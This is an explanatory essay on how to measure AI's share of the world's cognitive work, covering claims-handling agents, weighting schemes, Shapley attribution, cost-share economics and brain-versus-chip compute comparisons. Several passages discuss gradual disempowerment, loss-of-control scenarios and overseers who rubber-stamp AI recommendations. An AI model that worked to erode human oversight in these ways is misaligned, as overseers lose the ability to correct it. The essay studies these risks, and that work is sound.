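# Measuring how much of the world's cognitive work is done by AI and how much by humans

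## What is being measured, and why anyone wants the number

Measuring AI's share of the world's cognitive work means working out how much of the reading, reasoning, writing, judging and deciding behind a result machines do and how much people do. Economists, AI companies and researchers who study the risks of AI have all tried. Some compare computer hardware with human brains, while others count hours of work, lines of code or decisions. Their figures do not combine into one number because they measure different things.

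A small insurance claim shows most of what makes it hard to measure AI's share of cognitive work. In July 2025 the German insurer Allianz launched a system called Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an imaginary customer, Laura in Adelaide, who loses power for 20 hours and claims 250 Australian dollars for ruined food. Seven AI programs process her claim. One plans the workflow, another oversees data security, a third checks that her policy covers spoiled food, and a fourth checks that the weather records match her claim. A fifth looks for signs of fraud, and a sixth calculates the payment. The last reviews the process and summarizes the others' decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. Less than five minutes pass between Laura's filing and that final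 review.

The AI's share of the thinking depends on what one counts. It does nearly all of the steps but makes none of the final decisions, according to Allianz, which states that "payout decisions are never automated". Its share of the time depends on whether the employee spends ten seconds on the summary or ten minutes on the file. Somebody at Allianz also had to decide that spoiled-food claims under 500 dollars were simple enough for this treatment, and what the programs should check. Those decisions were made once but have shaped how every claim since is handled.

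Who is in charge is a separate question. On paper, the employee is. Suppose one employee reads each summary, opens the file when something looks odd, and sometimes overturns the recommendation. A colleague has approved hundreds of summaries without finding a fault and no longer reads past the first line. A chart of who performs which step would show no difference between them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes how people end up like the second employee. It warns that people develop a "zone of indifference" in which they accept decisions without further scrutiny, and that overseers who get too many requests for approval may start approving by rule of thumb. They then have little more than nominal authority, and in the worst case the firm keeps them in the process mainly so that there is someone to blame.

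According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company sends possible rejections to experienced claims handlers, trains employees to challenge the AI's recommendations, and has managers compare the AI's outputs with what actually happened to the claims. The company's own description of these safeguards does not show how often employees catch mistakes. In German pet insurance, Allianz settles many simple claims with no employee involved. It chooses to keep a person at the end of the Australian process and could stop doing so.

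### The terms

*Cognitive work* is reading, reasoning, writing, judging and deciding done by a person or a machine to bring about a result. This definition applies whether or not machines "really" think. A program does cognitive work when it reads Laura's policy and finds the clause that a clerk would otherwise have looked up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, similarly counts processing information, solving problems and making decisions among cognitive tasks, and excludes physical tasks. The *AI share* is the fraction of a stated total of cognitive work that AI does.

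An *AI model* is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a label. Most of today's models learned to do this from large amounts of data rather than from rules written by programmers. An *AI agent* is a model with added software that lets it use tools and take actions, such as creating files, searching the web or handing a subtask to another agent. It works towards a goal with little or no human oversight. Nemo's seven programs are agents with narrow jobs.

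Language models read and write text in units called *tokens*. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word claim summary is around 400 tokens. The model may have produced many more than that, because reasoning models also generate internal tokens that a count of the visible text would miss.

*Training* is how a model learns from data. *Inference* is running the trained model each time someone gives it something to do. The model was trained before Laura filed her claim, and handling the claim uses inference. Inference matters most for the question of who is doing the world's thinking at a given moment, and the computing power it uses is called *inference compute*.

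Engineers measure computation in *floating point operations*, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and a large language model performs billions of them for every token it writes. A FLOP count measures how much computation a machine does, roughly as calories measure a labourer's effort. Neither figure depends on whether the job was worth doing or the result was good.

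### Where the question comes from

Many people, such as investors and employers planning their hiring, have ordinary reasons to want to know AI's share of cognitive work. Much of the recent interest comes from a worry about losing control. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow version of this, in which human reasoning loses ground to machine methods that pursue whatever is easy to measure, possibly with no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), thought that failure would probably look different from the takeover imagined in much of the writing on catastrophic AI risk, in which a powerful system surprises its makers and seizes power.

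The main statement of the worry came six years later, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that firms, states and cultural life could each gradually adopt AI because it outcompetes people. In its account, institutions would then stop depending on human labour and thought, and humans could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system ever sought power.

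The process is hard to notice because each step can be sensible. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research institute RAND, its policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux points out that every move to delegate a decision might make perfect sense, while thousands or millions of them add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. Allianz, for example, has automated the checks on spoiled food and is now looking at travel delays, simple car claims and assessments of property damage. Nobody would call any one of these steps a transfer of power. If there is no event to watch for, the only way to see such a process is to measure it repeatedly and look at the trend, which is why Kulveit and his co-authors call for ways to detect and quantify it.

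Not everyone shares this worry. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', and identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Still, the idea has spread well beyond the forums where it began. Bengio and colleagues define "passive loss of control" in their glossary as a scenario in which wide adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decisions and other important functions. Someone who expects people to keep control of the decisions that matter should be just as interested in a measurement that could confirm it.

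### Capacity, activity and control

Distinguishing three quantities clears up much of the confusion about the AI share. *Capacity* is what AI could do with the available hardware, *activity* is what it actually does, and *control* is how far it determines what happens. The three often change separately, though they may move together in a fully automated process.

A data centre can hold enough chips to run a great many agents while the agents have little to do. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its Claude sessions spend most of their time waiting for a person to respond, so people limit how much the agents do. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of how people configure agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, distinguishes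 four layers, each contained in the one before: what AI can do, what suppliers have made usable, what workers use, and what workers have committed to AI by building it into the way a task gets done. If the layers nest this way, a figure for an outer layer is at best an upper limit for the ones inside it. An estimate of what AI *could* do in an insurance office may be far above what any insurer has handed over.

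AI can do most of an organisation's work without controlling it, and the companies that build the most advanced AI are probably the clearest example. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between carrying out the work, reviewing it and making decisions, any of which such a company can hand to its agents. They divide decisions into setting the direction of research and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or the release of a model. On their reading of the public evidence, agents now carry out most of the work and do much of the reviewing, while people still set the higher-level direction and approve the consequential steps. The report was written to alert policymakers and predicts that agents will take over decision-making next, so the researchers had no motive to understate how much has already been handed over. This makes their finding that people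 still make these decisions more credible, though it relies largely on what the companies choose to disclose about themselves.

Project Nemo divides work in the same way on a small scale. The coverage, weather and payout agents carry out the work, the audit agent reviews it, and the employee authorises. Allianz's managers set the direction when they designed the process.

**Control without much activity.** Boudreaux uses the term "agenda control" for cases where an AI makes no final choice but shapes which options people see. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and a program passes five of them to the manager, who reads their applications, interviews them and deliberates for a week before choosing. Humans did almost all of the cognitive work, measured in hours. But the program rejected 195 applicants in a moment, and if the best candidate was among them, the manager will never find out. The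 employee who reads Nemo's summary is in a similar but milder position, because the summary will leave out any fact that all seven agents missed.

A person can do a tiny fraction of the work behind a product and still determine what happens to it, as when a director spends one afternoon deciding whether to release it.

Control is the hardest of the three to pin down, partly because writers use the word for two different things. Bengio and colleagues mean control over the AI, which they define as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including stopping it when it misbehaves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is instead about whether people control the things they care about, and offers a framework in which humanity might keep that kind of control even without direct control over AI systems. An insurer whose staff don't know how the fraud agent works could still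 determine who gets paid if it had a person investigate every suspicious claim afresh. The second meaning is the one that matters for an AI share, because the worry is about outcomes. A rough test is whether the result would have been different if the person had wanted something else and had known enough to want it. Nemo's employee passes the first half because he or she can refuse. Whether the employee passes the second half depends on what the summary contains and how carefully he or she reads it.

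Participants in the study behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also readily distinguished handing over work from handing over decisions. They judged separately how much work an AI should carry out, how closely people should stay involved, how far the AI should lead, and who should hold authority over consequential decisions. These judgments were preferences, so they are not evidence of how authority is actually divided.

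Control leaves fewer records than activity, which shows up in computer logs and in companies' counts of the tokens they have sold, and researchers are still proposing what to measure. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the amount of money that AI spends unsupervised. They concede that many of the systems lack an external reference point, and they leave open how to distinguish AI that extends a person's abilities from AI that displaces a person's influence. Boudreaux would look at how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions the AI handles. Pistillo and his co-authors complain that disclosure by the AI companies themselves is voluntary and sporadic, and that each company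 uses its own metrics.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) reported in April 2026 that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, and proposed a mathematical model and metrics of its own. Anyone who wants a number today has to start from what people can count, which is mostly capacity and activity. Even then, the result depends on the unit. In the case of the spoiled food in Adelaide, the same question had three answers, depending on whether one counted steps, decisions or minutes, so the first step is to choose the unit for measuring the share.

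## Defining the share: units, totals and weights

Any AI share is a weighted average. Someone lists the pieces of work that make up the total, gives each piece a weight, and records how much of it AI did:

AI share = sum of (weight × AI's contribution) ÷ sum of (weight × all contributions)

In symbols this is Σwa ÷ Σw(a + h), where w is the weight of a piece of work, a is AI's contribution to it and h is people's contribution. If the contributions to each piece are fractions that add up to 1, the denominator is the sum of the weights. For example, if AI writes all of a memo with a weight of 1 and a third of a contract with a weight of 9, its share is (1 + 3) ÷ 10, or 40%.

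The arithmetic is simple, but whoever makes the estimate has to choose how to weight the work, which work belongs in the total, whether to include work that nobody would have done without AI, and how to divide work that people and AI did together.

### One office, five shares

An imaginary insurance office settles 10,000 claims a month. AI settles 9,000 small claims, each of which pays out 200 dollars, would have taken a person 6 minutes, and uses 20,000 tokens at a total cost of 50 cents. People settle the other 1,000, each of which pays out 20,000 dollars and takes 3 hours at 50 dollars an hour. To compare the two in tokens, we assume that an hour of human thought is equivalent to 30,000 tokens.

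| Weight | AI | People | AI share | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% | How likely is it that AI will settle a customer's claim? |
| Tokens | 180 million | 90 million | 67% | Who does most of the reading and writing? |
| Human hours | 900 | 3,000 | 23% | How much extra labour would the office need without AI? |
| Money at stake | 1.8 million dollars | 20 million dollars | 8% | How much of the money paid out depends on AI's judgment? |
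| Cost | 4,500 dollars | 150,000 dollars | 3% | How much of the budget for settling claims goes to AI? |

All five percentages are correct, so it could be truthful for a company selling the AI to advertise the 90% and for a manager trying to reassure the staff to quote the 3%.

The token share is the least stable. It depends on how many tokens are assumed to equal an hour of human thought, and halving that number to 15,000 would raise AI's share to 80%. AI's share also rises when a model uses more tokens to do the same work. If a new model settled the same claims but used 60,000 tokens on each small one, the share would rise to 86%.

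The hours in the table are those a person would have needed, however quickly the AI finishes. At 150 working hours a month each, the office would need six more employees to replace the AI. Hours are therefore a sensible unit for studying jobs, but someone has to estimate how long a person would have taken. An experienced clerk may need half as long as a new one.

Weighting by money at stake treats one hard claim as equal to 100 small ones. That suits an insurer worried about its losses better than it suits a regulator, because 200 dollars may matter more to a poor household than 20,000 dollars does to a business.

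If the price of running the AI fell from 50 cents to 5 cents a claim, its share of cost would drop from 3% to 0.3%, even though the AI and the people did the same work as before. One could instead value the AI's work at the wages it replaces, which are 45,000 dollars here. Its share would then be 23%, the same as for hours, because everyone in this office earns the same wage.

### The total

The same amount of AI work can be a large or negligible share, depending on the total it is measured against. Suppose that AI does work each week that would take people 4 billion hours. Suppose also, using illustrative round numbers, that a billion knowledge workers and 3.5 billion paid workers of all kinds each work 40 hours a week, and that 8 billion people are each awake for 112 hours. AI then does about 9% of knowledge work, 3% of paid work and 0.4% of the total when all waking human thought is counted.

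The widest total, all human thinking, includes daydreaming and watching television, which are not done to bring about a result. Paid work includes a lot of lifting and driving, and leaves out a parent working out a school application or a volunteer treasurer doing the accounts. Knowledge work fits most discussions of AI better, but it is hard to decide which jobs qualify, because nurses and electricians also make difficult judgments all day.

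Whichever total is used, AI's work and people's work have to cover the same activities. An AI company's token count includes help with homework and recipes. Dividing all of it by the hours of paid office workers would inflate the AI share, because this work would be counted when AI does it but not when people do.

### New work

*New work* is work that AI does and that no person would have done without it. Suppose the claims office has its AI write a personal note to each of 30,000 customers every month, explaining what their policy covers. A person would need 6 minutes for each note, so the notes count as 3,000 hours of work. AI's share by hours rises from 23% to 57%, and AI now appears to do most of the office's work, even though the employees still do everything they did before.

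A measure of how much human work AI has replaced should leave out the notes, because they replaced none, but a measure of how much of what customers read comes from a machine should include them. Valuing them at 3,000 human hours is generous in either case, since the office would never have paid 150,000 dollars for them. I would rather report new work on a separate line than include it in a single percentage.

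People also take up new work, which can lower the automated share. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe one possibility from earlier research, in which the automated fraction stays constant because people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, keep the list of tasks fixed and treat anything new as a better procedure for an old task. Tilling the soil, for example, is the same task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor. With a fixed list, new work cannot lower the automated share, so estimates made in these two ways are not comparable.

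### Splitting joint work

In the invented office, one person or one AI settled each claim, but a lot of real work is joint. Suppose an employee and an AI check a builder's invoice together and find 10,000 dollars of overcharging. The AI types 95% of their report. Working alone, the employee would have found 4,000 dollars of the overcharging and the AI 2,000.

The AI's share is 95% if measured by typing. That share is easy to measure but often misleading, since the employee may have told the AI exactly what to look for. A person could also type every word of a report whose conclusion came from an AI. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on accountability, points out that an AI can shape people's goals and judgments through its suggestions and clarifying questions, and the finished text alone won't show this.

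Another approach measures what would be lost without each party. Without the AI, the office would miss 6,000 dollars of overcharging, or 60% of the total. Without the employee, it would miss 8,000 dollars, or 80%. These add up to 140%, so they cannot both be shares. The overlap arises whenever each party makes the other more useful. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, gives a mathematical example in which a person reduces a problem to a simpler one, the AI uses that simpler problem to prove an intermediate result, and the person uses the result to finish the proof. If any step is missing, the others may be worthless.

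The *Shapley value* removes the double counting by averaging over the orders in which the parties could have joined. If the AI comes first it adds 2,000 dollars, and if it joins the employee it adds 6,000, which averages 4,000. The employee adds 4,000 or 8,000, which averages 6,000. The shares are 40% and 60%, and they add up. For n participants the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

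Here S is any group that excludes participant i, |S| is its number of members, and v(S) is what the group would achieve. The fraction in the first bracket is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes it as the unique fair way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. It is the only rule that meets a certain set of conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole and that a participant who never adds anything gets nothing.

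v(S) is hard to measure. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has three AI agents solve separate parts of a medical question and scores what each subset of agents produces. This works because the task can be rerun without one of the agents. Allianz's seven agents and one employee would form 256 possible groups, counting the empty one. Some work, such as a merger negotiation, can't be rerun without one of the participants.

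A division of credit that is fair in Shapley's sense can also differ from any ordinary idea of who did the thinking. Suppose an AI processes claims, but no claim can be paid without an employee's signature. Neither the AI's work nor the signature achieves anything without the other, so the AI and the employee each get 50%. The employee gets this share for being able to block payment, even if they sign without reading.

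*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) divides a single task by how much uncertainty the AI and the human each remove. Sorting a claim into one of 16 equally likely categories takes 4 bits of information, equivalent to the answers to four yes-or-no questions. If the task requires reducing the uncertainty to half a bit and the AI reduces it to 1 bit, the AI has done 3 of the required 3.5 bits, or 86%, and a person does the rest. The method assumes that human and AI effort are perfect substitutes and that human time is proportional to the uncertainty removed. I doubt that the second assumption holds for many tasks, because the cases the AI leaves unresolved are often the ones that take a person longest.

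Given these problems, it is better to report a range than a precise split. Suppose people in the claims office used AI on half of the hard claims. The AI share by hours is 23% if those claims count as entirely human work and 62% if they count as entirely AI work. *From Formulation to Articulation* advises against percentages altogether and prefers a description of what each party did. Such a description is practical for a mathematical proof but not for 10,000 claims a month.

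### How weights move real estimates

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, show how much depends on the weights. The two MIT researchers used O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which includes workers' reports of which tasks they perform and how often. They converted these reports into yearly counts, from 1 for the rarest tasks to 2,080 for tasks done hourly or more often, and divided each task's count by the occupation's total.

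On average, the three most frequent tasks in an occupation take about 31% of its labour. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so three of them would take only 16% if labour were spread evenly. Labour is even more concentrated across the whole economy, where the top 1% of tasks, about 85 of them, take 18% of labour and 23% of wages. Misjudging whether AI can do those 85 tasks will therefore make an estimate for the whole economy wrong, however carefully the other 8,400 are rated.

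Bouquet and Sheffi then applied their weights to ratings, published in 2023, of which tasks a language model could help with. They counted a task as exposed if a model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Tasks exposed to a chatbot alone make up about 15% of labour and 15% of wages. Those exposed to software built on language models make up another 42% of labour but 51% of wages, because better-paid people do more of them. These percentages are old estimates of capacity, so they matter less here than how much they change with the choice of weight.

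The share also depends on the total used. The 15% is a share of all labour, including manual work. If the total included only cognitive tasks, the share would be at least 20%, based on the paper's breakdown.

Frequency is an imperfect stand-in for time, as Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge. O*NET does not record how long a task takes, so their method treats every occurrence as equally long. Suppose a job consists of a five-minute check done every working day and a four-hour analysis done twice a month. The check makes up 92% of the job by frequency but 18% by hours. Bouquet and Sheffi tested their weights by assuming that non-routine tasks take longer. The original weights accounted for 86% of the variation in the new weights when they assumed these tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they assumed five times as long.

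Other researchers weight tasks by how important workers say they are, or count core tasks double. The choice of weights can reverse a finding. With Bouquet and Sheffi's weights, workers in more specialized occupations earn about 6% more for each standard deviation of specialization, but with importance ratings as the weights, they earn about 4% less.

### Why AI's share of cost can stay small

AI could take over nearly every task and still account for a small share of spending on the work. The reasoning goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, and spending moves to whatever remains hard to improve.

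For example, settling a claim might require reading the file and interviewing the customer, each of which takes an hour and costs 50 dollars. If AI takes over the reading for 50 cents, it does half of the tasks and replaces half of the human hours, but accounts for only about 1% of the 50.50 dollars that the claim now costs. The interviews become the bottleneck, because the office can settle only as many claims as its interviewers can handle, however cheap reading becomes.

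This assumes that every claim needs exactly one reading and one interview. In reality the office might read more and interview less. Economists describe this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 0 when the proportions are fixed and rises as it becomes easier to use more of one thing in place of another. If spending on the two tasks starts out equal, then after the price change

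spending on reading ÷ spending on interviews = (price of reading ÷ price of interviews)^(1 − elasticity)

If reading is a hundredth of the price of interviews, AI's share of spending is 1% at an elasticity of substitution of 0, 4% at 0.3, 50% at 1 and 99% at 2. So the bottleneck argument depends on the elasticity being below 1. Above 1, cheaper AI work replaces human work, and AI's share of spending rises.

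Aghion and colleagues extend the argument to a whole economy. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the automated share of tasks approaches 1. Payments to the owners of machines and other capital nevertheless level off at about a third of income, and workers still receive about two thirds despite doing fewer and fewer tasks. Automation raises capital's share of income while cheaper machines lower it, so the outcome depends on which happens faster. Aghion and colleagues say too little is known about automation to tell.

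Some historical evidence supports this. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income paid to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously over the same period. They also estimate that machines perform more than 85% of the tasks in making computers and electronics, but capital receives only about 46% of that industry's income. The second comparison is less reliable because they had ChatGPT list the tasks and judge which ones machines had taken over, and they call their numbers preliminary.

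Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that so much computing has not swamped human work because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers can invert it very quickly. Much has still changed, but a cost share can hide it. *Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025) argues that an industry's share of spending falls precisely because its output has become so abundant. Files that nobody had time to read now get read, yet the cost share goes down.

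Cost is also a bad early warning, because AI's share of it can stay low until the last task is automated. In the two-task office, AI's share is 1% while people do the interviews and becomes 100% when AI takes those over too.

### One index or several indicators

Combining the claims office's five shares into one number doesn't answer any of the questions in the table. Their plain average is 38%, and their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is 20%. An average also lets a rise in one share offset a fall in another. If AI's share of claims rose by five points while its share of the money at stake fell by five, the plain average would not change, even though the office would have moved important decisions from AI back to humans.

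An index can still be useful, such as for ranking countries. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026) sets out what the maker of an index should give readers, and builds an example called the Effective Cognitive Population. It multiplies a country's population by a measure of human capital, then adds a bonus of up to 100% for AI. The bonus is the product of two scores, one for digital infrastructure and innovation and one for regulation and ethics, so a country that scores zero on either gets no bonus. The index measures capacity rather than AI's share of cognitive work, but the same requirements apply to an index of that share.

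The maker of an index has to define what it measures and avoid counting anything twice. Shin dropped one part of the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness because it covered human capital, which the World Bank index in the same formula already included. Hours and wages overlap in much the same way in a measure of AI's share. The maker also has to disclose how far a high score on one component can offset a low score on another, publish the components beside the total, and test whether other reasonable weights would change the result; Shin tried 27 alternative rules.

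Publishing an index's components can show that its main result has less to do with AI than it seems. In Shin's AI index, 89 of the 144 countries ranked at least ten places higher or lower than they would by population, but Shin reports that most of this movement came from the adjustment for human capital.

Separate indicators are better than a single index for tracking whether thinking is moving from people to machines, because the differences between them are much of what one wants to know. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) reports AI investment, adoption, robots, electricity and jobs separately because a single index could hide how differently they behave. It also separates observed figures from projections. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website inspired by concern about gradual disempowerment, likewise gathers several indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and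 society. Each indicator still needs its own unit, total and weights, and a note on whether it includes new work and how it divides joint work.

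## Comparing AI computing power with human brains

Computing power is the easiest unit to find data on, because chip makers report their sales and publish how fast each chip runs. To compare it with human thinking, one treats the brain as a computer with a speed of its own and asks how many brains the hardware would match. A *brain-equivalent* is an amount of computing power judged equal to that of one human brain. The calculation is

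brain-equivalents = chips × operations per second per chip × fraction used for inference × utilisation ÷ operations per second of one brain

*Utilisation* is the fraction of its maximum speed that a chip reaches in practice. The last step is to compare the result with the number of people. The formula measures capacity unless it includes the inference fraction and utilisation, which bring it closer to measuring activity.

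The data on chips are fairly good. The speed of the brain is much less certain.

### How fast is a brain?

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because scientists understand reasonably well what it does. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions per second.

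The final multiplication assumes that the tissue a person uses to read a contract does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the tissue that detects edges. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled up from the same retina by number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10¹³, which differs from the volume-based estimate by a factor of ten.

Most recent estimates of this kind use 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a figure associated with a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). For that report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He gives most weight to estimating how many operations it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. A simplified version multiplies the number of connections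 between neurons by how often a signal crosses each one and by the operations needed to represent that signal. With 10¹⁴ connections, one signal per second and 10 operations per signal, the result is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Nobody knows these inputs precisely, and if each were ten times too low, the result would be a thousand times too low. Carlsmith finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

He also scaled up from parts of the brain that software can already imitate, as Moravec did, but trusted the results less. The retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, and it is unclear what the visual cortex is doing. Some newer models of retinal neurons suggest higher numbers.

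Landauer's principle suggests an upper limit on the brain's computing power. Under this principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, it can perform at most that many operations per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he puts the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP per second at under 10%. His fourth method, which he did not vet, is based on how much information the parts of the brain can send one another.

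Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. This is a weaker claim than saying the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and he warns against reading the number as the brain's unique equivalent. A better program might need far fewer operations. He also notes that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

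Some researchers prefer 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's figure. One argument for going lower is that a computer has to reproduce only what the brain's machinery does, not the machinery itself. The chemistry inside a neuron looks intricate, but so would the code of a chess program to someone who had never heard of chess. A programmer who knew what the chemistry was for might reproduce its function with little computation. This is a reason to doubt high estimates, but it doesn't favor 10¹⁴ over other low figures, and at least one person who spent months on the question using different sources again ended up close to 10¹⁵.

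### An early world total

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated the world's computing power by multiplying the number of installed devices of each type by their speed. They found that in 2007 all general-purpose computers, including personal computers, servers, phones and game consoles, could together carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second. That is about 64 times their estimate of the maximum number of nerve impulses per second in one human brain, 10¹⁷, which assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and up to 1,000 impulses per second.

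This result depends heavily on assuming that neurons fire at a maximum rate of 1,000 times a second. On average, they fire far less often. If the average were once a second, one brain would produce 10¹⁴ impulses per second, and the same computers would match 64,000 brains. There is also no particular reason to equate an impulse with a computer instruction.

The comparison also depends on which machines are counted. Hilbert and López left out specialised processors, although the ones they sampled had about 30 times the capacity of all general-purpose computers. Nearly all of that capacity was in graphics chips, from which Nvidia later developed its AI chips. A count that excluded specialised processors today would miss most of the hardware that runs AI.

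They measured installed capacity, most of which sat idle. They estimated from the time people spent at their machines that between 5.8% and 9.1% of the total was effectively used.

### OpenAI's chips

Current estimates measure AI hardware in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates OpenAI's computing power at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

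Because OpenAI did not publish a chip count, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates its computing power from the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI said its data centres could draw. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million of them. A newer Nvidia chip, the GB200, needs about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so 1.9 gigawatts of GB200s would equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales, which puts the total between these two figures. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

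An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or half as many on the more precise 16-bit numbers. At the 16-bit rate of 10¹⁵, one chip equals one brain by Carlsmith's central figure. On this basis, OpenAI had 1.7 million brain-equivalents, or about 0.02% of a world population of 8 billion. Using the 8-bit rate would double this estimate for the same chips and brains.

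The figures so far measure capacity. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 to run models, which leaves 870,000 chips for inference. In an estimate from that year, Epoch AI assumed that chips running models reach 5% to 30% of their maximum speed. At those speeds, the 870,000 chips amount to between 44,000 and 260,000 brain-equivalents, or at most about 0.003% of humanity.

Epoch AI's own calculation used an earlier, smaller fleet, with 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference. Epoch AI estimated that these performed about 10²⁵ operations a day and divided that by the daily output of a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second, which gives around 100,000 workers. This implicitly assumes a 24-hour workday. With an eight-hour day, the same computing power would match about 350,000 workers, still far below the roughly 7 million that Epoch AI obtained for the same company by counting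 tokens.

### All AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running at that point. If they take six, about 12 million were. The results below use the 16 million figure.

| Operations per second for one brain | OpenAI, brain-equivalents | All running AI chips, brain-equivalents | All running AI chips compared with 8 billion people |
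|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 170 million | 1.6 billion | 20% |
| 10¹⁴ | 17 million | 160 million | 2% |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.7 million | 16 million | 0.2% |
| 10¹⁷ | 17,000 | 160,000 | 0.002% |

Uncertainty about the brain's computing power changes the comparison by a factor of 10,000, while uncertainty about how many chips are running changes it by less than a factor of two, so better chip data would barely narrow the range.

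The last column gives machines as a percentage of people. AI's share of the total, which counts both machines and people, is almost the same except in the top row, where 20% becomes 17%. The choice of human total matters more. The 8 billion people in the comparison include babies and everyone who is asleep. If 16 million brain-equivalents running day and night are instead compared with a billion knowledge workers who each work 40 hours a week, AI's share of the combined hours is about 6% rather than 0.2%, with the same chips and the same estimate of the brain's computing power.

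Much of this hardware does not run chatbots or agents. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI, probably used less than half of the world's total. Google and Meta together own about a third of that total, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how both use AI chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see. Ranking posts is a kind of judging, so it may count as cognitive work, but almost all of it is new work, because employees would never have sorted a billion people's feeds by hand.

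Some who favour 10¹⁴ for the brain would make the total larger by also counting home computers, because they want to know how many copies of a human-level AI could run if it spread to most of the world's machines. That is a sensible question, but it is about future capacity.

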